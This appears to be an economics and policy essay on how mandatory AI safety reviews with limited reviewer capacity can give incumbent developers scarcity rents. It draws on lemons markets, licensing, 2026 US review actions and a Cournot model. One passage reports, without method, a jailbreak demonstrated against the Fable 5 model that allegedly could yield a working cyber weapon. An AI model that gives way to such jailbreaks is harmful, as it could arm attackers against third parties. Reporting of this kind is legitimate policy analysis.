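# When safety certification creates scarcity rents for incumbent AI providers

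## Certificates, licences and economic rent

Safety certification is a formal finding that a firm, or a product it sells, meets a safety standard. Many certificates are voluntary. Where the law requires one before sale, the certifier's speed matters as well as its strictness, because a firm cannot sell its product until the review is finished. Suppose four AI developers have each finished a new model, all four models are equally safe, and none may be sold without a review. The certifier has staff for three reviews this year, so three developers get approval and start selling. The fourth, which applied a week after the others, waits until next year.

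The fourth developer loses a year of sales, and its would-be customers buy from the other three or go without. Each of the three has one fewer rival, and so less reason to cut its prices. They earn more because there is a queue for certification and they were at the front of it, not because they did anything improper or built a better product than the fourth.

### What counts as rent

Economists call earnings of this kind a rent. The term originally referred to land, but it now covers any payment to the owner of a resource beyond what is needed to keep that resource in its present use. A field would still be there if the farmer paid half as much for it, but when farmers want more fields than exist, every landowner collects a rent. For a company, rent is measured against the normal return, which is a profit just large enough for investors to leave their money in the business. A scarcity rent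 is profit above the normal return that exists only because the number of approved sellers is limited.

High profits can have other causes. An innovator who brings out a better product earns more than the normal return until rivals copy it, and the prospect of that profit is a large part of why anyone pays for risky research. A firm with a long record of reliable products can charge a premium because buyers trust it. One way to tell these apart is to consider what would happen if the certifier approved the fourth model tomorrow. The scarcity rent would start to shrink at once. The reputation premium would survive because buyers would still know little about the newcomer, and the innovator's profit would last as long as the newcomer's model was worse.

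In practice, high profits usually combine a reward for innovation with scarcity rent. If rivals need six months to match a new model and then wait another year for review, the developer's high profits in the first six months are a reward for innovation. Much of what it earns above the normal return in the following year is scarcity rent. The company's accounts would show high profits for all eighteen months without separating the two.

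### The problem that certification is meant to solve

Certification would not be worth these risks if buyers could see for themselves what they were getting. Often they can't, and Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* how much damage that can do. He later shared the Nobel prize in economics for this line of work (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001).

In Akerlof's used-car example, put into dollars, owners hold cars worth anything from almost nothing to $2,000 to them, spread evenly over that range, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. If buyers could see quality, every car could be sold at a gain to both sides. But only the owner knows whether a given car is any good, so all cars must sell at one price. At $1,000, owners keep the cars that are worth more than that to them. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, who will not pay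 $1,000 for it. At $600, more owners withdraw and the average car on offer is worth only $450 to a buyer, so the sale fails again, as it does at every other price.

Akerlof said he chose cars because they are easy to understand. Real buyers know something about what they are buying, and real markets seldom vanish. But sellers of good products often cannot get a price that reflects quality, so they have less reason to make them. An AI developer that spends heavily on safety is in this position if its customers cannot distinguish its model from a careless rival's after trying both for an afternoon.

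Akerlof listed several remedies that had arisen without being planned together: guarantees, brand names, restaurant and hotel chains, and the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers. In discussing schools, he noted that a certifier helps only if buyers believe it. He also warned that such institutions are by nature few and large, so power can become concentrated in them. His example was India's managing agencies, the merchant houses whose backing persuaded outsiders to invest in new ventures. He wrote that an agency known for honest dealing earned a monopoly rent to the extent that such services were scarce. Even a reputation premium can therefore include some scarcity rent if something prevents other honest firms from proving themselves.

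### Friedman's three grades of control

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) distinguished three grades of government response to hidden quality, from weakest to strongest. Under registration, anyone may practise a trade after putting their name on an official list. His example is the taxi driver, whose number a passenger can give to the police. Under certification, a public body vouches for those who pass a test, but anyone else may do the same work. In most American states of his day, anybody could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed the examination could call themselves certified public accountants. Under licensing, a person or firm needs legal permission, called a licence, to sell at all, and anyone who practises without one faces a fine or jail.

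The step from the second grade to the third matters most for rent. Suppose that certified accountants set the examination so hard that few newcomers pass. Their fees rise relative to those of uncertified accountants, and at some point clients decide that the certificate is not worth the difference. Uncertified accountants therefore limit what certified ones can charge, which is why Friedman called certification without licensing a half-way house. With voluntary certification, the fourth developer could sell its model straight away, perhaps at a discount, and the other three would have to take that into account when setting their prices. They would not face this competition under a licensing requirement, because the fourth could not sell until it had a licence.

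Friedman thought that certification answered nearly every argument for licensing that rests on buyers' ignorance. Once buyers have the information, he argued, they should be free to choose an uncertified doctor. He allowed one kind of exception, for harm to third parties, which economists call external harm and he called "neighborhood effects". For example, an incompetent physician may start an epidemic that harms people who never chose that physician. A certificate doesn't protect them, because it informs only the physician's patients. Only a rule that binds both sellers and willing buyers can prevent such harm.

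He did not think the exception justified licensing doctors in practice. That judgement depended on how much harm he thought bad doctors do to strangers and how much medical monopoly does to patients. Someone who accepts his whole analysis of prices can still conclude that the exception justifies licensing a product that endangers more people. For example, an AI model that helped one customer attack a hospital's computers would hurt patients who had never heard of the developer.

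### How a voluntary certificate becomes a licence in practice

Friedman noticed that certification tends to lead to licensing, as when legislators in many states reserved more and more tasks for certified accountants. But this change can happen without such a law, because uncertified sellers limit prices only while buyers are free to choose them.

Food is the best-documented case. In *Lessons from Private Food Safety Standards as a Governance Mechanism*, Henson traces the history to a 1990 change in British law, the "due diligence" defence. To use it, a food business had to show that it had taken active steps to make sure its food was lawful, even if another company had made it. Supermarkets could no longer rely on a supplier's word. They first sent their own inspectors, which was expensive, and then agreed on common standards that independent auditors could check. No statute requires a food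 factory to be certified to these standards, but the big chains may refuse to buy from a factory that isn't, and Henson describes the standards as mandatory in effect in many food markets.

In his account, changing supplier became slower and more expensive while supermarkets did their own inspecting, because an inspector had to approve each new supplier. This unintentionally gave existing suppliers some protection from competition. He also says that five or six standards now cover most of the world's more than 100,000 certified food factories. A certificate that so many competitors hold may be compulsory and expensive, but it can hardly be scarce. Compulsory certification makes a scarcity rent possible, but it produces one only if reviews or reviewers are also in short supply.

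Insurers and inspectors can have the same effect as large buyers. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-protection association publishes. Many state and local governments adopt the Code as law. Testing laboratories, insurance underwriters, electrical inspectors and contractors also use it to decide what is acceptable, so a product outside the Code faces rejection even where the Code is not law.

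Something similar has begun among firms that use AI in their work for others. Under Microsoft's *SSPA* programme, which sets privacy and security rules for the company's suppliers, a new supplier that uses AI systems in its work for Microsoft cannot start until it has completed the compliance process. In the *SSPA Program Guide*, Microsoft asks such suppliers for an independent assessment or a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. A supplier that fails can still sell to other buyers, but that option is worth less if many other large buyers ask for the same documents.

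### Standard, cost and capacity

A barrier to entry is anything that stops or delays a firm that could otherwise sell at a profit. Some economists reserve the term for burdens that entrants must bear but incumbents, the firms already selling, never did. Under either definition, people who complain of "barriers" in safety regulation may mean any of three different things.

| Obstacle | Whom it keeps out | Effect on safety |
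|---|---|---|
| High standard | Sellers whose products fail it | Improves, if the tests measure the real danger |
| High compliance cost | Firms too small to spread the cost, whether their products are safe or unsafe | Improves only as far as the money buys safer products or better evidence |
| Limited certification capacity | Whoever is late in the queue, whether their products are safe or unsafe | No gain beyond what a prompt review would bring |

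A standard can be hard to meet without addressing the danger it is meant to reduce. Friedman cites a Maryland law, which the state's courts later struck down, that required new barbers to study bacteriology and the histology of hair, skin and nerves. The law certainly kept people out of the trade, but it probably did little to make haircuts safer.

Compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet a standard and prove that it does. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025), makers of surgical instruments in Pakistan face costs of up to €200,000 in their first year under the European Union's rules for medical devices. A manufacturer that exports a million instruments can absorb that, but a small workshop may have to give up the European market even if its instruments are good. The World Bank recommends tiered standards, so that small firms can start at a basic level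 and move up instead of facing requirements that only dominant incumbents can meet. This works only where the lower tier covers products that can do less harm, because a small firm's product can be as dangerous as a large one's.

Certification capacity is the number of reviews that approved bodies can complete in a given time. It depends on what the World Bank calls quality infrastructure: reliable measurement, laboratories, inspectors, certifiers, and the accreditation bodies that check the certifiers. A legislature can adopt a strict standard in a day, but training people to test against it may take years. Until they are trained, safe and unsafe products are both kept off the market. If reviews work, they would keep the unsafe products out anyway, so the delay adds no protection. It does harm if the products waiting for review are safer than the older ones customers are still using. If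 reviewers often miss dangers, extra time might allow someone to find them, but that is a reason to make reviews more thorough rather than to leave finished products unexamined.

The three are easy to confuse because each affects the others. A stricter standard usually means more hours of testing per product, so a certifier that doubles its tests without adding staff will complete about half as many reviews. A long queue raises compliance cost because the applicant keeps paying its engineers while it waits. And a limit on numbers can look like a concern for quality. Friedman recounts that in the 1930s a council of the American Medical Association, the doctors' professional body, wrote to medical schools that they were admitting more students than they could train properly. Within a year or two every school had cut its intake. The schools had reason to comply, because in almost every state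 a doctor needed a degree from a school on the approved list, which was nearly always the council's own. Friedman took the cuts as strong evidence that the council was restricting the number of doctors. The Depression may also have reduced applications and school budgets, and he gives no figures that would separate the two causes. Nor does he show that the council was wrong about the training. But the remedy for overcrowded classes could have been more teachers, and on his account the letter led only to fewer students.

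### Rent-seeking and regulatory capture

Rent-seeking is spending effort or money to gain or keep a rent through the rules, instead of earning more by making something buyers value more. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates at the public's expense. A rent can exist without either, as in the case of the four developers, where nobody lobbied and the certifier was honest but short of staff.

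The dispute over the Electrical Code is an unusually clear case of rent-seeking. Indian Head made a plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and asked the association to add it to a Code that permitted steel. An expert panel agreed. Before the members voted in 1980, Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, arranged with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal. Allied alone paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. The proposal lost by four votes. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, and the Supreme Court refused Allied the immunity from antitrust law that companies enjoy when they lobby a government. The two agencies had said that private standards can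 help competition, and that a firm which gives accurate evidence of a rival product's dangers will generally be within the law, but Allied was held liable for packing the meeting with voters.

Capture tends to be less visible. Friedman quotes the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found that three quarters of American occupational licensing boards consisted entirely of people who already held the licence. Friedman reasoned that barbers care a great deal about the rules for barbers, while their customers barely think about them. He argued that the people a board turns away are the most likely to object, but they go into other work and lose interest. This is more likely of a would-be barber than of the fourth developer, which has a finished model, investors to answer to, and strong reason to keep complaining.

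## Where AI developers need approval in 2026, and where capacity is short

No AI developer in the United States needs a licence to sell a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Congress has passed no law creating such a licence, and President Trump's main order on the subject expressly does not create one. So the example of four developers competing for three reviews is still hypothetical, and the profit that certified firms might earn from a shortage of reviews is mostly hypothetical too. But in the summer of 2026 federal officials twice kept finished models from the public and began helping to choose who could use new models early. The bodies that would review models if Congress made review compulsory are small.

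### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

In May, some officials wanted the government to get first access to new models without being able to block them, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump signed roughly that policy on 2 June 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave officials sixty days to devise classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models cross it.

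Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to thirty days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early mainly to find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems.

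The order's thirty days come before release to the trusted partners, not before general release as many accounts have it, so the public may wait longer. Thirty days is the limit on early access, and the order does not require officials to reach any decision by then. It sets no pass mark and no penalty for a developer that releases a model over officials' objections. It also creates no enforceable rights, so a company stuck in a queue could not sue under it. Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

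Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Three days later, the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies, but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported some of the terms from people who knew about the meetings. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose developers do not release the trained parameters, if they are state of the art and pose a national-security risk. One of her sources said that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Developers are to submit a version as close to launch as possible, and officials from several offices review it.

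During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment where even the developer's own employees have limited access. If so, the review would delay the launch and also leave the developer's engineers without their best model for up to a month, because AI companies use their unreleased models in their own work.

Secrecy is itself an obstacle to entry, because only a company that knows the threshold can plan its tests and launch date around it. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations of the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, and that smaller and open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

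Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Nolan's sources disagreed about whom this helps. Developers trying to catch up with the leaders may face fewer hurdles if they release open weights. But customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", much as supermarkets came to insist on certified food factories. That would happen only if customers found out which models had been reviewed and treated review as a recommendation. Small developers can reasonably fear this outcome, but it is still speculative.

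### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power against Anthropic, one of the leading US developers. It sent a letter ordering the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5, the model for general use, three days earlier, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* noted. Its counterpart, Mythos 5, had weaker safeguards and went to fewer users. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

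In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) thought the department was most likely relying on its export regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but far from certain. When a customer abroad uses Fable over the internet, the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers, and it is unclear whether that counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to such remote access.

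The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, identified in reports as Amazon, had demonstrated one on Fable. He said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew of them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

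Amazon had conflicting interests. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it loses money when Anthropic cannot sell, but it also develops its own models. According to Rozenshtein's description of their accounts, neither side attributed a commercial motive to Amazon, and a trusted partner is supposed to report dangerous flaws.

The government's motive is more disputed. Officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive, and his department had earlier declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was fighting the company in court over it. This looks like a grudge, but it is also consistent with officials being alarmed by a demonstration and acting against the one model they had seen fail. Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model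 disappear*, found it hard to tell which, and criticized the government for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds. A published threshold would at least have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic as it would treat a rival.

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes how the ban was loosened in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a select group of "trusted" American companies and agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the directive, and by 1 July Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide. It had gone off the market in the week of its launch and stayed off for just under three weeks.

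There is little evidence of whether, or how much, Anthropic's rivals gained when officials kept its model off the market. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) reported a warning from the research firm Gartner that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using, and that this block probably wouldn't be the last. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes. These are predictions, and they come without a count of customers who actually switched.

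Usage figures would be hard to interpret in any case. Customers had had Fable for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout, and customers who went back to them took no money to a competitor. Any gain for rivals came from an official's decision about one company, and would not have been a capacity rent, because nobody was waiting for a reviewer.

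### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had its own new model, GPT-5.6, ready in late June and had planned an open launch. At the government's request, it instead began with a preview for a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, a think tank. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for broad release, so the public waited about two weeks. Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, objected to the wider trend, warning that restricting access to the best American models could undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026).

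No published order required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen the government force two of a competitor's models off the market. According to Sacks, this happened after the competitor refused a request. A company in OpenAI's position may well treat the next request as mandatory. Insurance Journal (2026) concluded that the administration had created the licensing regime it had disclaimed on 2 June, and several other commentators described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

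They are right about the effect on those launches, but their description of the system goes too far. A licence normally comes with criteria that an applicant can read and a decision that it can rely on afterwards, and OpenAI had neither. This may be worse for an entrant than a real licence, because a developer with a large staff in Washington can call the officials concerned and find out what would satisfy them, while a new company may not know whom to call.

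Government influence over customer lists became more regular in July. On 14 July the White House, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon launched Gold Eagle, a scheme for coordinating with AI companies on software vulnerabilities. The advocacy group Protect Democracy, in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), says the scheme is voluntary and rests on no new statutory authority. Three days later CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the latest models, citing two people familiar with the matter.

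Until then, the developers had decided who got early access. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave chosen organisations early use of Mythos so that they could fix their own systems, and OpenAI had a similar consortium called Daybreak. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases, which can be true even if officials approve the lists of partners. The Next Web, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, argued that if developers cannot release their best models until the government accepts the list of partners, the government controls distribution, whatever it calls the programme.

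Here the buyer needs the approval, which changes who could profit from scarcity. A short list reduces the developer's sales but benefits the organisations on it, because a security company with access to a new model in July can offer its clients something that a competitor without access cannot. The Information, in *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, suggested that trusted-partner status might be among "the hottest tickets in corporate America", and reported that nobody outside the administration knew how membership worked. Foreign buyers are even less sure of their position. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the export directive blocked it within days. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner under the new framework, according to Axios' *White House plans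 to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

### How many models could the government review?

The main US office for testing frontier models, outside the intelligence agencies, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, and cannot stop a developer from selling a model. Its web page describes its work as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

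CAISI has about $15 million to spend in 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the other $5 million is half of a federal technology fund's $10 million loan, which is spread over two years. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does similar work for a country with far fewer frontier developers, has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts the funding ratio at about eight to one, but it leaves out the loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

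Transformer found that the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. This comparison is rough, because CAISI may have reported problems privately, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. People who follow the center rate its technical staff among the best in Washington, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the gap.

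CAISI's problems go beyond money. In April the White House removed its new director after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now also its acting director. In October, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to its science and cyber chiefs. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. CAISI had tested Fable only days before the government took the model off the market, and the results seem to have made little difference.

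However, CAISI's budget is a poor guide to the capacity of the June order's review, because the NSA, a far larger organisation, decides which models count as covered. The number of NSA staff who can test AI models is secret. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a wider safety review would need experts in biology and model behaviour, whom the NSA may not have.

A queue can form even when the government has enough reviewers for the year as a whole. Suppose every review took the full thirty days and each team handled one model at a time, finishing twelve a year. If five developers each released four new models a year, the government would need only two teams. But developers tend to finish new models at about the same time, because each hurries to answer the others. If four models arrived in one month, two teams would need two months to review them, and the developers of the last two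 would lose a month of sales for reasons unrelated to safety.

Congress has discussed giving CAISI more money. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that reached the House science committee in June, would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules currently allow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that this would let the center do a little more of its current work, and do it a little better. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million, but its sponsors have not introduced it. OpenAI is among those asking for more support for CAISI, which would be surprising if it profited from scarce reviews.

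### Private evaluators and Connecticut's limit of five

Governments can leave some testing to private organisations, but very few of these have the access that a thorough review requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

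That makes four organisations embedded at two companies, with METR working at both. None of them certifies anything, and neither company needs their consent to sell. If a law required their approval, the shortage could be severe at first, because a newcomer would have to compete for the time of people whom the largest developers already employ or host. It is harder to say how long the shortage would last. Few evaluators have deep access, partly because few people can do the work and partly because developers have let few in. A legal right of access would quickly solve the second problem, but not the first.

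Connecticut's pilot programme instead limits the number of certifiers. It allows no more than five independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to audit or certify AI developers. This doesn't cap the number of reviews, because a busy IVO can hire more staff, and five large IVOs might review more models than twenty small ones. Having few certifiers also makes it easier for the state to check the quality of their work, which is a sensible aim for a pilot.

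If demand grows and the number of IVOs stays at five, the IVOs could raise their fees, and some of the scarcity rent would go to them instead of to the approved developers. Developers could refuse to pay only while the certificate remained voluntary in practice as well as in law.

### Europe's notified bodies

EU law already provides for outside approval of some AI products, though mostly not frontier models. The *AI Act* (2024) imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, a company must show that it meets the Act's requirements. Most makers of hiring or credit-scoring software may assess their own products. Some makers of biometric systems, and makers of AI components for products that already need outside inspection, must use a notified body, an organisation that a member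 state has designated to assess such products. If no notified body has capacity, these companies cannot sell their products, a problem that makers of medical devices know well.

Frontier models come under separate rules. A developer must tell the European Commission about its most capable models, test them and reduce serious risks, but it does not need approval before it sells them. The Commission can later require a developer to restrict a model or take it off the market. Notified bodies therefore affect frontier developers mainly through their customers. For example, a company that builds a medical device on somebody else's model may have to wait for a notified body to certify the device.

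Nobody has yet had to queue for a certificate under the EU's high-risk rules, because the EU has postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review (July 2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems and on 2 August 2028 for the rest. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards were not ready. Postponement prevents a scarcity rent because sellers don't yet need approval, but it also leaves the public without the rules' protection until then. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on whether member states use it to designate and staff more notified bodies. That might prevent a queue from forming; otherwise, the same shortage will arise in 2027 and 2028.

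### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The power to block a model is different from a rule that every model needs approval, and the difference is crucial for scarcity rent. If the regulator is too short of staff to review a new model, the model can still go on sale unless the law requires approval first.

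Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the three, it is the clearest case of a condition of sale, and the one where a shortage of reviewers would most directly protect developers already approved. The amount of protection would depend on details such as whether the regulator had a deadline and whether each new version of an approved model needed a fresh review.

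Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and the government would have to step in to stop a release. A slow regulator would therefore do little to help incumbents, but it might also do little for the public, because dangerous models would reach the market along with safe ones whenever officials fell behind.

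The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is harder to classify. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for certain harms to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. According to Transformer, the draft relies on these powers and the power to block, and does not generally require approval before sale. But staffing the evaluator positions would take many qualified people, and a limit on growth that applied equally to leaders and followers could keep the followers from catching up. Most of the measures would take eighteen months to start, which would leave some time for hiring.

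A narrower requirement can also create a bottleneck. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license IVOs, and frontier developers would have to have one as their auditor, though they could ignore its recommendations. If only a few IVOs held licences and all were fully booked, a new developer with a safe model would be unable to comply, while an established developer that already had an auditor would comply even if it ignored the auditor's advice.

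## How a limited number of approvals becomes profit

The Cournot model is a standard way for economists to put numbers on a case like the four developers competing for three reviews. In this model, a few firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to sell based on what it expects the others to sell, and the price settles at the level where buyers buy everything offered.

AI developers can reasonably be described as choosing a quantity first, even though software costs almost nothing to copy, because they need chips and data centres to serve their customers and must commit to them well in advance. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

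### Three sellers or four

In this invented example, each subscription sells for 100 − Q dollars when developers sell a total of Q million subscriptions a year. A subscription costs its developer $40 to provide, including a normal return for investors, and each developer also pays $10 million a year for certification.

A developer that sells more subscriptions earns the price minus $40 on each additional one, but it also lowers the price of all its other subscriptions. Selling more stops raising its profit when its margin in dollars equals its own sales in millions. If n identical developers each sell q million subscriptions, the margin is 60 − nq. Setting that equal to q gives q = 60/(n + 1). Each developer's profit before certification is its margin times its sales, or (60/(n + 1))² million dollars.

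With three developers, each sells 15 million subscriptions at $55 and earns $225 million before paying for certification. With four, each sells 12 million at $52 and earns $144 million. The table deducts the $10 million for certification. Customers' gain is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they do pay, and total welfare is that gain plus the developers' profits.

| Certified developers | Price | Profit of each ($ million) | Customers' gain ($ million) | Total welfare ($ million) |
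|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70.00 | 890 | 450 | 1,340 |
| 2 | $60.00 | 390 | 800 | 1,580 |
| 3 | $55.00 | 215 | 1,012.5 | 1,657.5 |
| 4 | $52.00 | 134 | 1,152 | 1,688 |
| 6 | $48.57 | 63.5 | 1,322.4 | 1,703.3 |
| 17 | $43.33 | 1.1 | 1,605.6 | 1,624.4 |

A fourth approval costs each incumbent $81 million a year, or $243 million for all three. The entrant makes $134 million after paying for its certificate, and customers gain $139.5 million. Society gains only $30.5 million, because most of what the entrant and customers gain is money the incumbents lose.

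Most of the fall in price comes with the first few sellers. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) applies a Cournot benchmark to AI and likewise finds that moving from monopoly to a small oligopoly matters far more than moving from ten firms to twenty-five. A certifier that can handle only one or two developers therefore harms customers much more than one that can handle ten.

The queue accounts for only part of the $215 million that each of three developers earns. If only four companies in the world could build such a model, each would still earn $134 million with prompt certification, because skill and chips would be scarce. The other $81 million is scarcity rent from the missing review. If seventeen companies could build one, nearly all of the $215 million would be scarcity rent.

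Suppose that the fourth approval went to the highest bidder, and that an incumbent could buy it and leave it unused. The three incumbents together would pay up to $243 million to keep it off the market, more than the $134 million it is worth to the entrant. But no incumbent would outbid the entrant alone, because it would pay more than $134 million to save itself $81 million, while the other two would benefit from the higher price without paying. Any two incumbents could profitably outbid the entrant together if they trusted each other to pay. Incumbents would face the same problem of who pays if they lobbied to keep reviews scarce.

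A second seller would cut a lone incumbent's profit by $500 million and would make $390 million. So the first developer to get a certificate has the strongest reason to block others, and it doesn't need an ally to do so.

### Too few sellers, and too many

If anyone could get a certificate for $10 million, seventeen developers would enter this market, and an eighteenth would not cover its costs. But total welfare is highest with six. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, attributed this gap to business stealing. When the fourth developer enters and sells 12 million subscriptions, each of the other three sells 3 million fewer, so total sales rise by only 3 million. The entrant earns revenue from all 12 million, but three quarters of them replace other developers' sales, and society still bears the full cost of certifying the entrant.

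Mankiw and Whinston calculated that in markets of this kind, seven firms can enter where three would be best, and twenty-six where eight would be. They concluded that a licensing fee could raise welfare and that removing an artificial limit on entry could lower it. In the subscription example, a fee of $50 million a year on top of the cost of certification would leave six developers in business. The government would collect $300 million a year that developers would otherwise have kept or spent on surplus certificates.

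A cap of three sellers is therefore too tight, but it still produces more total welfare than unlimited entry. Customers have good reason to prefer unlimited entry, because they are $593 million better off with seventeen sellers than with three. Total welfare counts a dollar of developer profit the same as a dollar of customer benefit, so someone who gives customers more weight will want more than six sellers.

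The argument also assumes that all products are the same. If customers value variety, an entrant gives them something that it cannot fully charge for, and Mankiw and Whinston showed that free entry may then bring in too few firms. Differences in firms' costs can have the same result, according to Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero in *Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms*. AI models do differ. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases through Microsoft's cloud and through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. They found that no single model dominated across uses, and that models of similar measured intelligence often led in different uses. The best number of AI developers is therefore probably higher than an economic model with identical products suggests, though nobody can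 say by how much.

The answer also depends on when developers learn of the limit. Counting only $10 million as the entrant's cost is right if it has already trained its model, because refusing it a review does not recover the training money. Suppose instead that developers have not yet trained their models, and that training would cost each of them another $90 million a year. Five developers could then just break even, but total welfare would be highest with two. A limit announced years ahead might prevent some of this duplicated spending, while an unexpected queue only leaves existing models idle.

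These totals exclude harm to third parties. If the fourth model were expected to cause more than $30.5 million of such harm a year, approving it would lower welfare even though customers wanted it.

### What a month's delay is worth

A queue usually delays entry rather than preventing it. In the example, each month the fourth developer waits is worth $6.75 million to each incumbent, a twelfth of $81 million. The fourth developer forgoes $12 million a month in profit, before certification costs, and customers lose about $11.6 million.

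A developer's ability to make up the loss from waiting depends on how long its product will sell. A three-month wait takes up 2.5% of the earning life of a machine that sells for ten years, but 25% of an AI model's if better models replace it after a year. In the AI model's case, the wait cuts the fourth developer's annual profit, before certification costs, from $144 million to $108 million. The developer can't recover those three months by selling for longer, because its rivals will release their next models regardless of its delay.

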